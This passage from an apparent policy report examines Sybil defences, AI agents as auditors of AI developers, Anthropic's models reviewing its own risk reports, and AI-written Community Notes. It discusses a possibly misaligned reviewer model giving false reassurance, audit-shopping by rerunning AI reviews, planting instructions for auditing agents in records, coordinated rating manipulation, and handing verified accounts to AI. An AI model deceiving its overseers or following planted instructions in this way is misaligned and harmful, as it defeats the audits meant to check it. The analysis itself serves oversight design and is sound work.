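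Vouching is less drastic. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people vouched for by someone trusted. According to Willison (2026), contributors can vouch for a newcomer in a GitHub comment, or "denounce" a bad one, which blocks that account. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds. Projects can also combine their lists, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, so someone trusted by one project may gain entry to others. Inspect Evals has a similar restriction within a single project, requiring contributors to get approval in advance.

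If a newcomer needs only one person to vouch for them, one contributor with poor judgment could admit any number of fake identities run by the same operator (Sybil identities), and a shared list would spread the mistake to other projects. When people vouch in public comments, maintainers can at least find out who vouched for a bad account.

The meaning of a vouch also varies between projects, since one may hold a video call first and another may ask only for a sensible introduction. Typically it means that an existing contributor expects the newcomer's work to be worth reading. That keeps out many careless submissions, but Jia Tan could easily have earned a vouch.

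### One credential per person

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil identities completely. The authority has to make sure everyone gets exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check. It must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

A personhood credential digitally proves that an account belongs to a real and distinct person without revealing who that person is. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that neither the issuer nor websites be able to trace how the person uses it, even if they compare records.

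The person first enrols with an issuer, perhaps a government office that checks tax numbers. When a website later requires proof, the person's device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This proof shows that the visitor holds a valid credential and, if the site requires it, that they haven't already used it there. The person appears under a pseudonym specific to that site, so the site can ban someone and refuse them a new account without learning their name.

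A person limited to one credential per issuer can still get several credentials by using several issuers. Adler and colleagues favour having multiple issuers so that none gains too much power. If a site accepts credentials from m issuers and allows k accounts per credential, one person can open up to m × k accounts. With four issuers and one account per credential, two people could open eight accounts.

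The largest deployment is World, an iris-scanning company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Porcelli reports that it had verified about 18 million people by its own count, compared with 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. In April 2026, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) described plans to use it on Zoom calls and tests of it with DocuSign signatures. World has since made its app available in more than 150 countries, but people must still visit one of its scanning devices to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

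EU countries must offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026. Porcelli proposes that an issuer check the wallet and then give the person a limited number of anonymous tokens to use on websites. People can still get around the limit, because current wallets let them use several pseudonyms with the same issuer and collect a new set of tokens under each.

### Real people, borrowed accounts

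The best-documented failure concerns Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019 that aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) analysed its first three years. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, but the paper's findings are unflattering to the network.

Idena tested all participants simultaneously, as Douceur's result requires, using human attention as the scarce resource. Every one to three weeks, everyone had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes. Bots failed these tests during the study period, and the researchers estimate from anecdotal evidence that even unusually quick people could manage only two or three accounts.

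Real people solved the puzzles, but operators whom the researchers call puppeteers often controlled their accounts. The puppeteers recruited participants and obtained their secret keys, although the rewards were only $2 to $14 per round. By May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6% of those in the network, controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and the distribution of almost half the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

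Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred this control from transaction records. For example, accounts in the same group acted simultaneously or in sequence and sent their earnings to one wallet. Some participants may have knowingly paid a service to manage their accounts. But such services would normally advertise and draw complaints from dissatisfied customers, and the researchers found an unlikely absence of both. Photographs from one group also showed children taking part.

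Operators with many accounts had a much smaller share of votes than of accounts. From March 2021, they could run many accounts through one node (a computer that helps operate the network), but each node had only one vote. Sharing a node was cheaper, so they gave up votes to save money. In May 2022, groups of more than 15 accounts had about 61% of accounts but 2.4% of votes. An operator who wanted to influence a safety standard might instead pay for more nodes to get more votes.

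### What the defences prove about the 40 reviewers

Each defence establishes a narrow fact about an account.

| Defence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fee or puzzle | Somebody met the cost of the account | Whether one party met the cost of many |
| Trust graph | The account has links to trusted accounts | Whether its owner earned those links honestly |
| Vouch | An existing contributor accepted the newcomer | Whether the newcomer has other accounts |
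| Personhood credential | A distinct person holds the account | Who directs the account and what the person thinks |

If both operators in the 40-reviewer example are individuals with one credential each, a rule of one account per person would reduce the 40 accounts to five. If they are companies, 37 of their employees could each open an account with their own credential and paste in an agent's review. All 40 accounts would then belong to different people.

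A credential would not show that any of those people had read the release, was free of its authors' interests, or had formed a separate view. It can't even show that its owner is using the account, since in Porcelli's design a rented token looks the same as one a person has given to their own program. People who read the release themselves may still share blind spots.

Anonymous credentials can make it harder to check whether reviewers are independently controlled, because they hide the fact that 20 reviewers have the same employer. The Linux kernel instead requires reviewers to have a known identity.

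*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a human so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. This would address the example more directly, because the project could keep all 37 reviews and report that they came from two operators. But *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities.

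### Who pays for the protection

Requiring credentials would exclude some genuine participants. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A system based on iris scans doesn't require official identification, but people have to reach a scanner and be willing to use it. A government could also silence critics by denying them credentials.

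People may stay quiet even if the cryptography works, because they fear somebody will connect their comments to their name. In Porcelli's design, a state that ran the issuer would know who had enrolled and how often they renewed their tokens, though not which sites they visited. Websites could still link visits through internet addresses. An AI developer's employee who wanted to anonymously report a fault in a safety test might not take the risk.

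Credential renting is hard to prevent. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the guarantees hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share credentials and automated agents can't generate them. Adler and colleagues recommend regular checks that the original holder still has the credential, and warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to AI. Frequent checks inconvenience honest users, and Idena's puppeteers prospered despite checks every few weeks.

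Credentials still make large campaigns harder, because each person has only a few to rent and a site can ban the ones it catches. Finding millions of willing people is much harder than inventing millions of names, but finding 37 people is not much harder than inventing 37 names, and matching Idena's highest reward for each person would cost $518 a round. A project with 40 reviewers could protect itself more easily by asking each one who runs the account and having them explain a finding in a live conversation. Officials can't do that with millions of commenters, so credentials may be worth their drawbacks in a large consultation if people without one can still submit evidence.

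## Can an AI agent be an independent auditor of an AI developer?

Fake reviewers are hardly a problem in an audit of an AI developer, because the auditor is a named organisation working under a contract. The developer owns nearly everything worth checking, such as unpublished test results and staff discussions, and this is a harder problem. An AI agent could read much more of this material than a team of people could. Anthropic has already had its own models read some of its internal material and review its safety reports.

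### What current rules say about AI auditors

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign up must test a model for serious risks themselves and have qualified "independent external" evaluators test it. They can skip the outside tests if the model is no riskier than a suitable earlier one, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified.

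The code defines these evaluators as natural or legal persons who don't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and whose conclusions the company doesn't control. An AI agent is neither a natural person (a human being) nor a legal one (such as a firm), so it can't fill this role itself. But a qualified firm could have agents do most of the work. The code's examples of suitable expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' relevant experience, describe people, and its provisions on external evaluators set no conditions for the AI tools those people use.

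ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) applies to bodies that certify a company's AI management system, roughly the policies and procedures by which the company controls its AI work. It has clauses on impartiality, conflicts of interest, staff competence, outsourcing and remote audits, but no separate clause on AI auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the standard regulates independence of control but not independence of components or evidence.

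Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028, while the comparable laws in California and New York don't, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). During debate on the bill in May, a state senator complained that it would let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. CNHI reports that amendments then clarified who could do the audits and what an audit had to include.

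The final text from the Illinois General Assembly requires each audit report to list the personnel involved, describe the methods and the information reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. None of the audit provisions mentions AI reviewers. A firm could therefore have an AI agent examine the records and a person sign the report. Readers might learn of the agent's role from the description of methods, but the Act doesn't specifically require the firm to name the model it used.

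Experience in financial auditing suggests that firms may not check automated tools closely unless a rule requires it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2025 review by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how these tools affected audit quality.

### Keeping auditors free of commercial influence

Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessors usually get access to a developer's private information by negotiating individual contracts. The public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An assessor who wants another contract therefore has a reason to soften its findings.

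Their proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People who move between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before taking on certain work. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

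Employees of organisations that already assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, co-wrote the paper. These organisations could gain from a larger audit market, but the proposed restrictions would apply to them too.

A waiting period makes no sense for an AI agent, but a developer can shop for a lenient auditor much more easily when the auditor is an AI. Suppose a developer has an AI agent review its safety report, and each review has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem. If the reviews' errors are independent, a developer that runs ten reviews has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean result (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and it could publish only that one. Hiring ten human audit firms would be expensive and hard to keep secret. A rule on AI audits would therefore need to cover every run, including those the developer would rather not publish.

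Financial independence from the developer also doesn't guarantee that an auditor can detect deception. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would see more private information and rely less on what the company told them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

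### Grading independence from 0 to 3

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that calling an audit simply "independent" hides too much. They grade control, components and evidence separately.

| Grade | Control ("principal") | Components ("substrate") | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account of what it did |
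| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs the agent can't change but the company running it can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools, with at most a shared cloud service | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses |
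| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI model, a separate route to the data, and components that others can verify | Records made inside protected hardware that certifies which code ran |

The top two evidence grades prevent different kinds of tampering. For grade 2, outsiders hold a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, so if anyone later changes a record, the log will no longer match the fingerprint. The company could still invent a record before adding it to the log. Grade 3 prevents this too, unless somebody has compromised the hardware, but it doesn't show that the certified code worked correctly.

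Ghanem and Al-Bander intend grade 3 on components for a combination of several vendors' models and fixed, rule-based checks that anyone can rerun. If either side won't disclose its components, this grade can't exceed 1. The evidence grade is the grade of the weakest record the auditor's opinion relies on.

Each record must also state what it covers, since an authentic record may be incomplete. In one archive of 3,413 web addresses, 74 readings stopped exactly at the tool's size limit of about 8 megabytes. A signature on such a record would prove that nobody had changed it, but not that it contained the whole page.

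The auditor first lists the agents and tools on both sides, then maps who pays, hosts and can instruct each party. The auditor next compares the components and grades the records, then tests the agent's behaviour with a different system. AI may gather evidence at any stage, but a named person must sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it. The published report gives all three grades, and the overall grade is the lowest of them. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 0 overall for using the audited company's model to read the agent's own account.

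### Grading the 40 reviewers and an internal audit

In the 40-reviewer example, the 37 agents get a 2 for control if both operators are separate from the project, or a 0 if the people who wrote the tests also run the agents. The scale assumes a paid auditor, so it doesn't quite fit volunteers. For components, the agents get at most a 1, because the project hasn't said which models its authors and reviewers used. For evidence, they get a 1 if they relied on logs held by GitHub, or a 0 if they accepted the authors' own account of the results. The overall grade is therefore 0 or 1.

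The three people score higher than the agents on components, earning a 3, because a person who repeats a check shares no AI model with the work. But if they rely on the same records as the agents, their overall grade can't exceed 1 either. The number of reviewers doesn't affect the grade, so 37 agents rank no higher than a single agent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's invoice example, in which a company's audit team uses a second agent to recheck the first, is an ordinary internal audit. It scores 1 for control, 0 for components and 1 for evidence. Its overall grade is 0, the same as if the first agent had vouched for itself.

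In their numerical model, this audit reports 5.9% of the detectable faults that the first agent missed. The model assumes that shared components hide 90% of these missed faults from the second agent. The second agent catches 9.9% of the missed faults, and the audit team is assumed to report 60% of those it catches.

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 90% and the 60% themselves rather than taking them from field data. When they varied the first from 80% to 95% and the second from 40% to 80%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. They warn against quoting these figures as detection rates for a real system.

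The model also assumes that, without tamper-evident records, the internal audit can't detect altered logs or secret cooperation between the two agents. It leaves out false alarms. It also leaves out any faults that the human auditors find themselves, so a competent team that read a sample of the invoices could do much better than 5.9%.

### Is the lowest grade a good summary?

The argument for using the lowest grade is that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness. An auditor under the company's control can keep quiet, an auditor running on the same model as the first agent can miss what that agent missed, and false records can mislead an honest and capable auditor. An average would let a high grade for control offset worthless evidence.

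The table shows how the rule ranks eight kinds of audit in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model. The last column gives the share of missed faults that each audit reports for the fault type it handles worst, out of four.

| Audit | Control, components, evidence | Overall grade | Worst-case detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent vouches for itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
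| Outside firm, same model family | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, different models, certified records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, middle grades throughout | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, different models, certified records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different models, certified records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

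The ranking is partly wrong even by the model's own figures. A rule requiring an overall grade of 2 would reject the internal team with different models, which detects 51.6%, and accept an outside firm that detects 45.8%. Two audits with the same grade of 1 detect 0% and 51.6%. These problems arise because a 1 for control and a 1 for components don't represent equal weaknesses. If Ghanem and Al-Bander had divided one of the scales more finely, some overall grades would change even though the audits were the same.

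Averaging the three grades would be worse than using the lowest. After putting the grades and the detection rates on a common scale, Ghanem and Al-Bander found that the average made 92% of the 64 possible combinations look better than they were, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Multiplying the grades made only 16% look better than they were, but it understated the value of more audits. The lowest grade is a reasonable warning because it is easy to understand and shows where an audit is weak, but it is a poor pass mark, and readers should look at all three grades.

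The scheme measures an auditor's independence, not its skill, so three high grades wouldn't show that the auditor had asked the right questions. It has hardly been used outside the paper. One company that provides verification services gave itself a 2 for both control and evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander remark that this is only a grade-0 claim, because the company graded itself.

### When Anthropic's models reviewed Anthropic's reports

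Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing its tests and their results. For Claude Opus 4.7, it gave a near-final draft of the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) to Claude Mythos Preview for review. Mythos Preview was a more advanced model that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly. According to the blog rentierdigital.xyz, it could read most internal Slack channels, including most discussions about alignment, and could direct other agents to investigate specific points. Mythos Preview raised two issues, and Anthropic printed its review word for word in the system card.

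Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5 for its August 2026 risk report, which assesses whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew, or redacted too much of it. The review took 24 minutes and began with an acknowledgement that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's work.

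METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the same section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions. It expects different terms for future reviews.

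METR was less independent than its outside position suggests, and the AI reviewer was even less so. Anthropic chose the model, the question and the records. The section's main subjects were Mythos 5 itself and an unnamed "Model 2", according to the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The review scores 0 for control and components on Ghanem and Al-Bander's criteria, and at most 1 for evidence, since Anthropic controlled the records. The section claims that hidden, severe misalignment in Anthropic's models is very unlikely. If that were false, the reviewer could be misaligned itself, and its reassurance would be worth little.

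The review could still find other kinds of error. If staff had left a known incident out of the draft, Mythos 5 might have found a discussion of it on Slack, which METR couldn't search. The model wouldn't share a human author's reasons for omitting the incident, although its training and instructions might make it reluctant to criticise Anthropic. The grades don't reflect the advantage of being able to search Slack, because they measure whether somebody could have altered the records, not how many of them the reviewer saw.

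Outside readers need a check on what a developer leaves out of its risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found the August report moderately reassuring, but only on the presumption that Anthropic wasn't silently omitting the worst. The AI review makes such an omission less likely if Mythos 5 saw the relevant records and Anthropic published everything the model found, but readers have to trust Anthropic on both points.

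People had done part of this work before. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted passages to METR and an internal team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR could object publicly, subject to the terms of its agreement, and its staff didn't rely on Anthropic for instructions.

Checking a report for omissions is also different from judging its argument. METR judged the argument of another Anthropic report, from February 2026, which concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. After seeing additional non-public material, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 was instructed to check whether the draft of the August report matched what Anthropic knew. A report can pass that check and still draw too confident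 a conclusion. Models may be weaker at spotting this, since the best one in the TASTE study agreed with experts about safety research only 60% of the time.

According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tested whether models rated a transcript higher when told that Claude had written it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clear favouritism, but for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The small difference is encouraging, but a model that ignores who wrote a transcript could still miss a fault because it has the same blind spot as the model it is reviewing.

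### The same model in an outside auditor's hands

An outside firm could run the same Claude model on the same records. The firm would choose the questions, repeat the review with different instructions and decide which findings to investigate. It could also publish unfavourable findings, unless its contract gave the developer a veto.

These changes improve control, but they wouldn't help the auditing model detect faults hidden by shared components. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, moving the audit to an outside firm that uses the same model family raises the share of faults reported only from 5.9% to 8.9%. If the firm also switches to another vendor's model and tools, the share rises to 45.8% under the assumed rates.

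If the developer hosted the model, it might also be able to see what the firm was asking. When evaluators test a company's model, the EU code bars the company from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. It is less clear whether this rule protects an auditor who uses the model as an assistant.

Confidentiality rules could lead auditors to use the developer's own model. In Illinois, developers may require auditors to read sensitive material on the premises and may restrict notes and copies. Sending that material to another vendor's model could give it to a competitor. An auditor could instead bring a model with downloadable weights and run it on an isolated computer, though that model might be less capable.

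### Scale, cost and continuous checking

The best argument for AI auditors is that people can read only a small part of a developer's records. Suppose that 20 entries in a log of 100,000 reveal a serious problem. A person who reads 1,000 entries at random has an 18% chance of seeing any of the 20. An agent that reads them all and recognises half of such entries would almost certainly find one, if its errors were independent of one another. But if all 20 entries describe the problem in a way that the agent doesn't recognise, it will miss every one, so it would still be useful for a person to read a random sample as well.

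AI reviews are also fast enough to repeat. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, while Mythos 5 finished its review in 24 minutes. The tasks are very different, but a developer could rerun a 24-minute review for every draft. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a model or the software around it changes. An annual audit on its own could therefore be out of date for most of the year. They recommend combining periodic deep assessments with continuous automated monitoring, which could alert auditors when an earlier conclusion no longer holds.

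An AI agent could also examine material that a developer is unwilling to show to people. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. For example, an agent could read the details of a dangerous experiment and tell the auditor only whether the staff had followed the required safeguards. The agent could run on a computer without an outside connection, and the developer could delete its working files afterwards. The auditor wouldn't learn the details, but would have to rely on a summary that they couldn't compare with the original.

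### What the auditor still needs from the developer

An auditor with a capable agent still depends on the developer for access. Mythos Preview could read most of Anthropic's Slack channels, but an outsider can't tell what was in the others. The Illinois Act is stronger on access than a developer's voluntary offer because it entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. It doesn't settle what happens if the developer and the auditor disagree about what is necessary. If the developer withholds a file, an agent can ask for it, but only a person or firm with a legal right to the file can make the developer hand it over.

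The records may also be unreliable, because a developer could alter them or hide instructions to the agent in them, much as in the invoice example. An agent's ability to read a million entries doesn't help if the entries have been altered. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that an auditing agent may also run on the audited company's computers with the company's credentials. Tamper-evident records would prevent some of these problems, but the developer would need to start keeping them before the auditor arrives.

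Some of the most important facts may not be written down. Staff could have raised a concern in a meeting, or stopped using Slack for sensitive subjects once they knew an AI agent would read it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to staff interviews as well as documents. An agent could conduct those interviews, but an employee who fears retaliation would have to trust it not to pass the answers on to the developer. That would be hard if the developer had supplied the model and could read its logs.

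## Can AI agents contribute while only people's judgments are counted?

An auditor who has an agent search a developer's records can check the agent's findings before signing the report. Public projects can divide the work similarly by accepting drafts and fault reports from agents but counting only people's judgments. The largest trial of this arrangement is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

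AI systems have been able to write Community Notes since September 2025, but only people can rate the notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) defend this design by arguing that people trust a note because of who evaluated it, so it matters less who drafted it. Three of the researchers worked for Community Notes.

### How the rating model works

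Volunteers rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the programme's original title, describe a model that predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is apart from anyone's viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, fᵤ, by the note's position, fₙ. This product raises the prediction when the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The model estimates these positions entirely from the ratings, placing people close together if they rate notes similarly.

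The model's fitting procedure finds values that match the actual ratings, but it penalizes large ones. The penalty is five times heavier on iₙ than on fₙ, so the procedure attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks.

Suppose that everyone who rates a note finds it helpful, and that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.2 for each of them. The note's own term and the viewpoint term then have to explain the remaining 0.8. Suppose also that every rater's position is either +0.5 or −0.5. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on iₙ currently works like about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. With the raters' values held fixed, the model chooses iₙ and fₙ to minimise

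Σ(0.8 − iₙ − fᵤfₙ)² + 9iₙ² + 1.8fₙ²

If all k raters come from one side, the solution is iₙ = 0.8k / (9 + 2.25k). If they are evenly split, the viewpoint terms cancel and iₙ = 0.8k / (9 + k).

| Ratings, all "helpful" | Note's own term (iₙ) | Note's position (fₙ, ignoring sign) | High enough to appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from one side | 0.25 | 0.63 | No |
| 100 from one side | 0.34 | 0.85 | No |
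| 1,000 from one side | 0.35 | 0.89 | No |
| 5 from each side | 0.42 | 0 | Yes |

Ten ratings from both sides can raise iₙ higher than a thousand from one side. However many like-minded people add ratings, iₙ stays below 0.8 / 2.25, or about 0.36. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus* that the viewpoint term absorbs the support of a narrow group, even a large and unanimous one. The real system also re-estimates the raters' values as new ratings arrive, so the exact figures would differ.

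Wojcik and colleagues compared the model with a simpler rule that accepted notes if at least 84% of ratings were "helpful". In a survey of Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the simpler rule. The researchers used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, so the 41% probably overstates the model's effect. A later survey of the model, which also included some lower-scoring notes, found a 26% reduction in agreement.

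### What happened when AI began writing notes

An AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes that pass automatic checks, such as a check that nearly all their links work. After that, its record determines how much it may write. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) defines a writer's "hit rate" as the share of its recent notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and a rate of 20% allows 500. X labels the notes as AI-generated. A software project could similarly limit how many faults an operator's agents may report, based on how many of their earlier reports maintainers confirmed.

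The best comparison of AI and human notes is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), for which Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The study used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right.

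Even so, X showed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, but the difference in the share of notes that would have been shown was not statistically significant.

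When raters criticised a note, they said it wasn't needed in 36.6% of cases for AI notes and 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer often took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them. AI code reviewers have a similar weakness. They comment more readily on defects than on whether a change makes sense.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of their 31,464 notes, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. But AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. The higher rate is therefore weak evidence that AI writes better notes, and it doesn't contradict the lower rate for AI that Li and Bakker found.

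AI's share of the notes that readers see has grown quickly. An early analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of them each day. By May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote just over half, according to the news site Indicator. In June, one system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that X showed. Miller and colleagues, who built it, work for Community Notes.

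The Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings, partly because it withdraws a note when early ratings suggest it will fail. Human writers haven't clearly cut back either, since R Street found that they wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. But the Community Writer drafted 41% of all proposed notes in June. Raters can reject bad notes but can only approve corrections that someone has written, so this share gives one operator a large influence over what people can choose from.

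The Community Writer also learns from past ratings what people are likely to find helpful. Li and colleagues had warned that such training could produce notes that are persuasive but wrong. The results above can't rule this out, because they measure what raters thought of the notes, and raters can be mistaken.

People can also take part earlier. In February 2026 X introduced notes that an AI drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes and 211,850 pieces of feedback. The notes generally improved, and the AI was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context. But X showed them less often than notes written only by people or only by AI, mainly because too few people rated them.

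### Where human judgment runs short

The shortage of raters affects the whole programme. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed every check except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have reached it with more ratings like those they already had.

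Requiring fewer ratings would make it easier for attackers to get notes published. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note if the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for several notes that X published earlier. In simulated attacks, five accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0% under the present system. But one established account could suppress only 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%.

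Coordinated rating happens. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note, which had been public, lost that status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this. The journalists found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another.

A group can also try to make its members appear to disagree. Selvam and colleagues calculated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes above the threshold. They tested only the core model, without X's other defences, and X has since added protections against this attack.

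Even honest raters can cause errors. In a simulation in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the model was highly accurate when 2,000 people each rated all 2,000 notes, but it made more mistakes when people preferred to rate notes from their own side.

The model also measures only one kind of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found, alongside the left-right divide, a second one that they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement along the second divide and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, but the model's single scale can't show that people on one side of the second divide supported them.

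Raters who consult AI are harder to detect. Li and Bakker found that 2.6% of human-written notes cited X's chatbot, Grok, and some raters presumably ask it too. The Community Writer also runs on Grok models, so if raters on both sides ask Grok about a note that Grok wrote, they may all accept the same mistake. The scoring model would then count their agreement as support across viewpoints. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI argue against a note and another argue for it, with the rater judging between them. That would help only if at least one of the AIs identified the error.

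### A truthful way to report review

A project with 40 reviewers can't use this model, because it learns people's viewpoints from long rating histories. But it can copy the separation between contributing and judging, and report each in its own place. The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tags do part of this for authors. A fuller report on a review would have five fields:

1. How many unconnected people judged the work themselves.
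2. Who operates the agents, how many each operator ran, and whether it has a stake in the result.
3. Which model families the agents used, and which the authors used.
4. How many separate faults the reviewers found, and what happened to them.
5. Which objections remain open, and whom the project asked.

To fill in the first two fields, the project would ask every account who runs it and whether a person formed the judgment. If an account doesn't answer, the project should list it as unknown instead of counting it as a person. It should also count a fault once, even if 20 agents report it.

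In the 40-reviewer example, the project announced that its release was "reviewed by 40 contributors with no outstanding objection". With some invented details, an accurate version might read:

> Three people with no known ties to the authors or to one another read this release and judged it ready. Two operators, neither with a stake in it, ran 37 AI agents (20 and 17) on models from one family. The authors used the same family to write some of the tests. The reviewers reported 48 separate faults. The maintainers confirmed and fixed 30 (4 found by people, 26 by agents) and rejected 18, publishing their reasons. No reviewer's objection remains open. The project did not ask the organisations that use these tests whether they agree with the release.

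This credits the agents with most of the fault-finding without presenting them as 37 independent opinions. Readers also learn that agents and authors may share blind spots, and that the lack of objections is weak evidence of what users think. If the project has room for only one sentence, it could write, "Three people and two operators' AI agents reviewed this release."

Readers can check some fields much more easily than others.

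| Field | What readers can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
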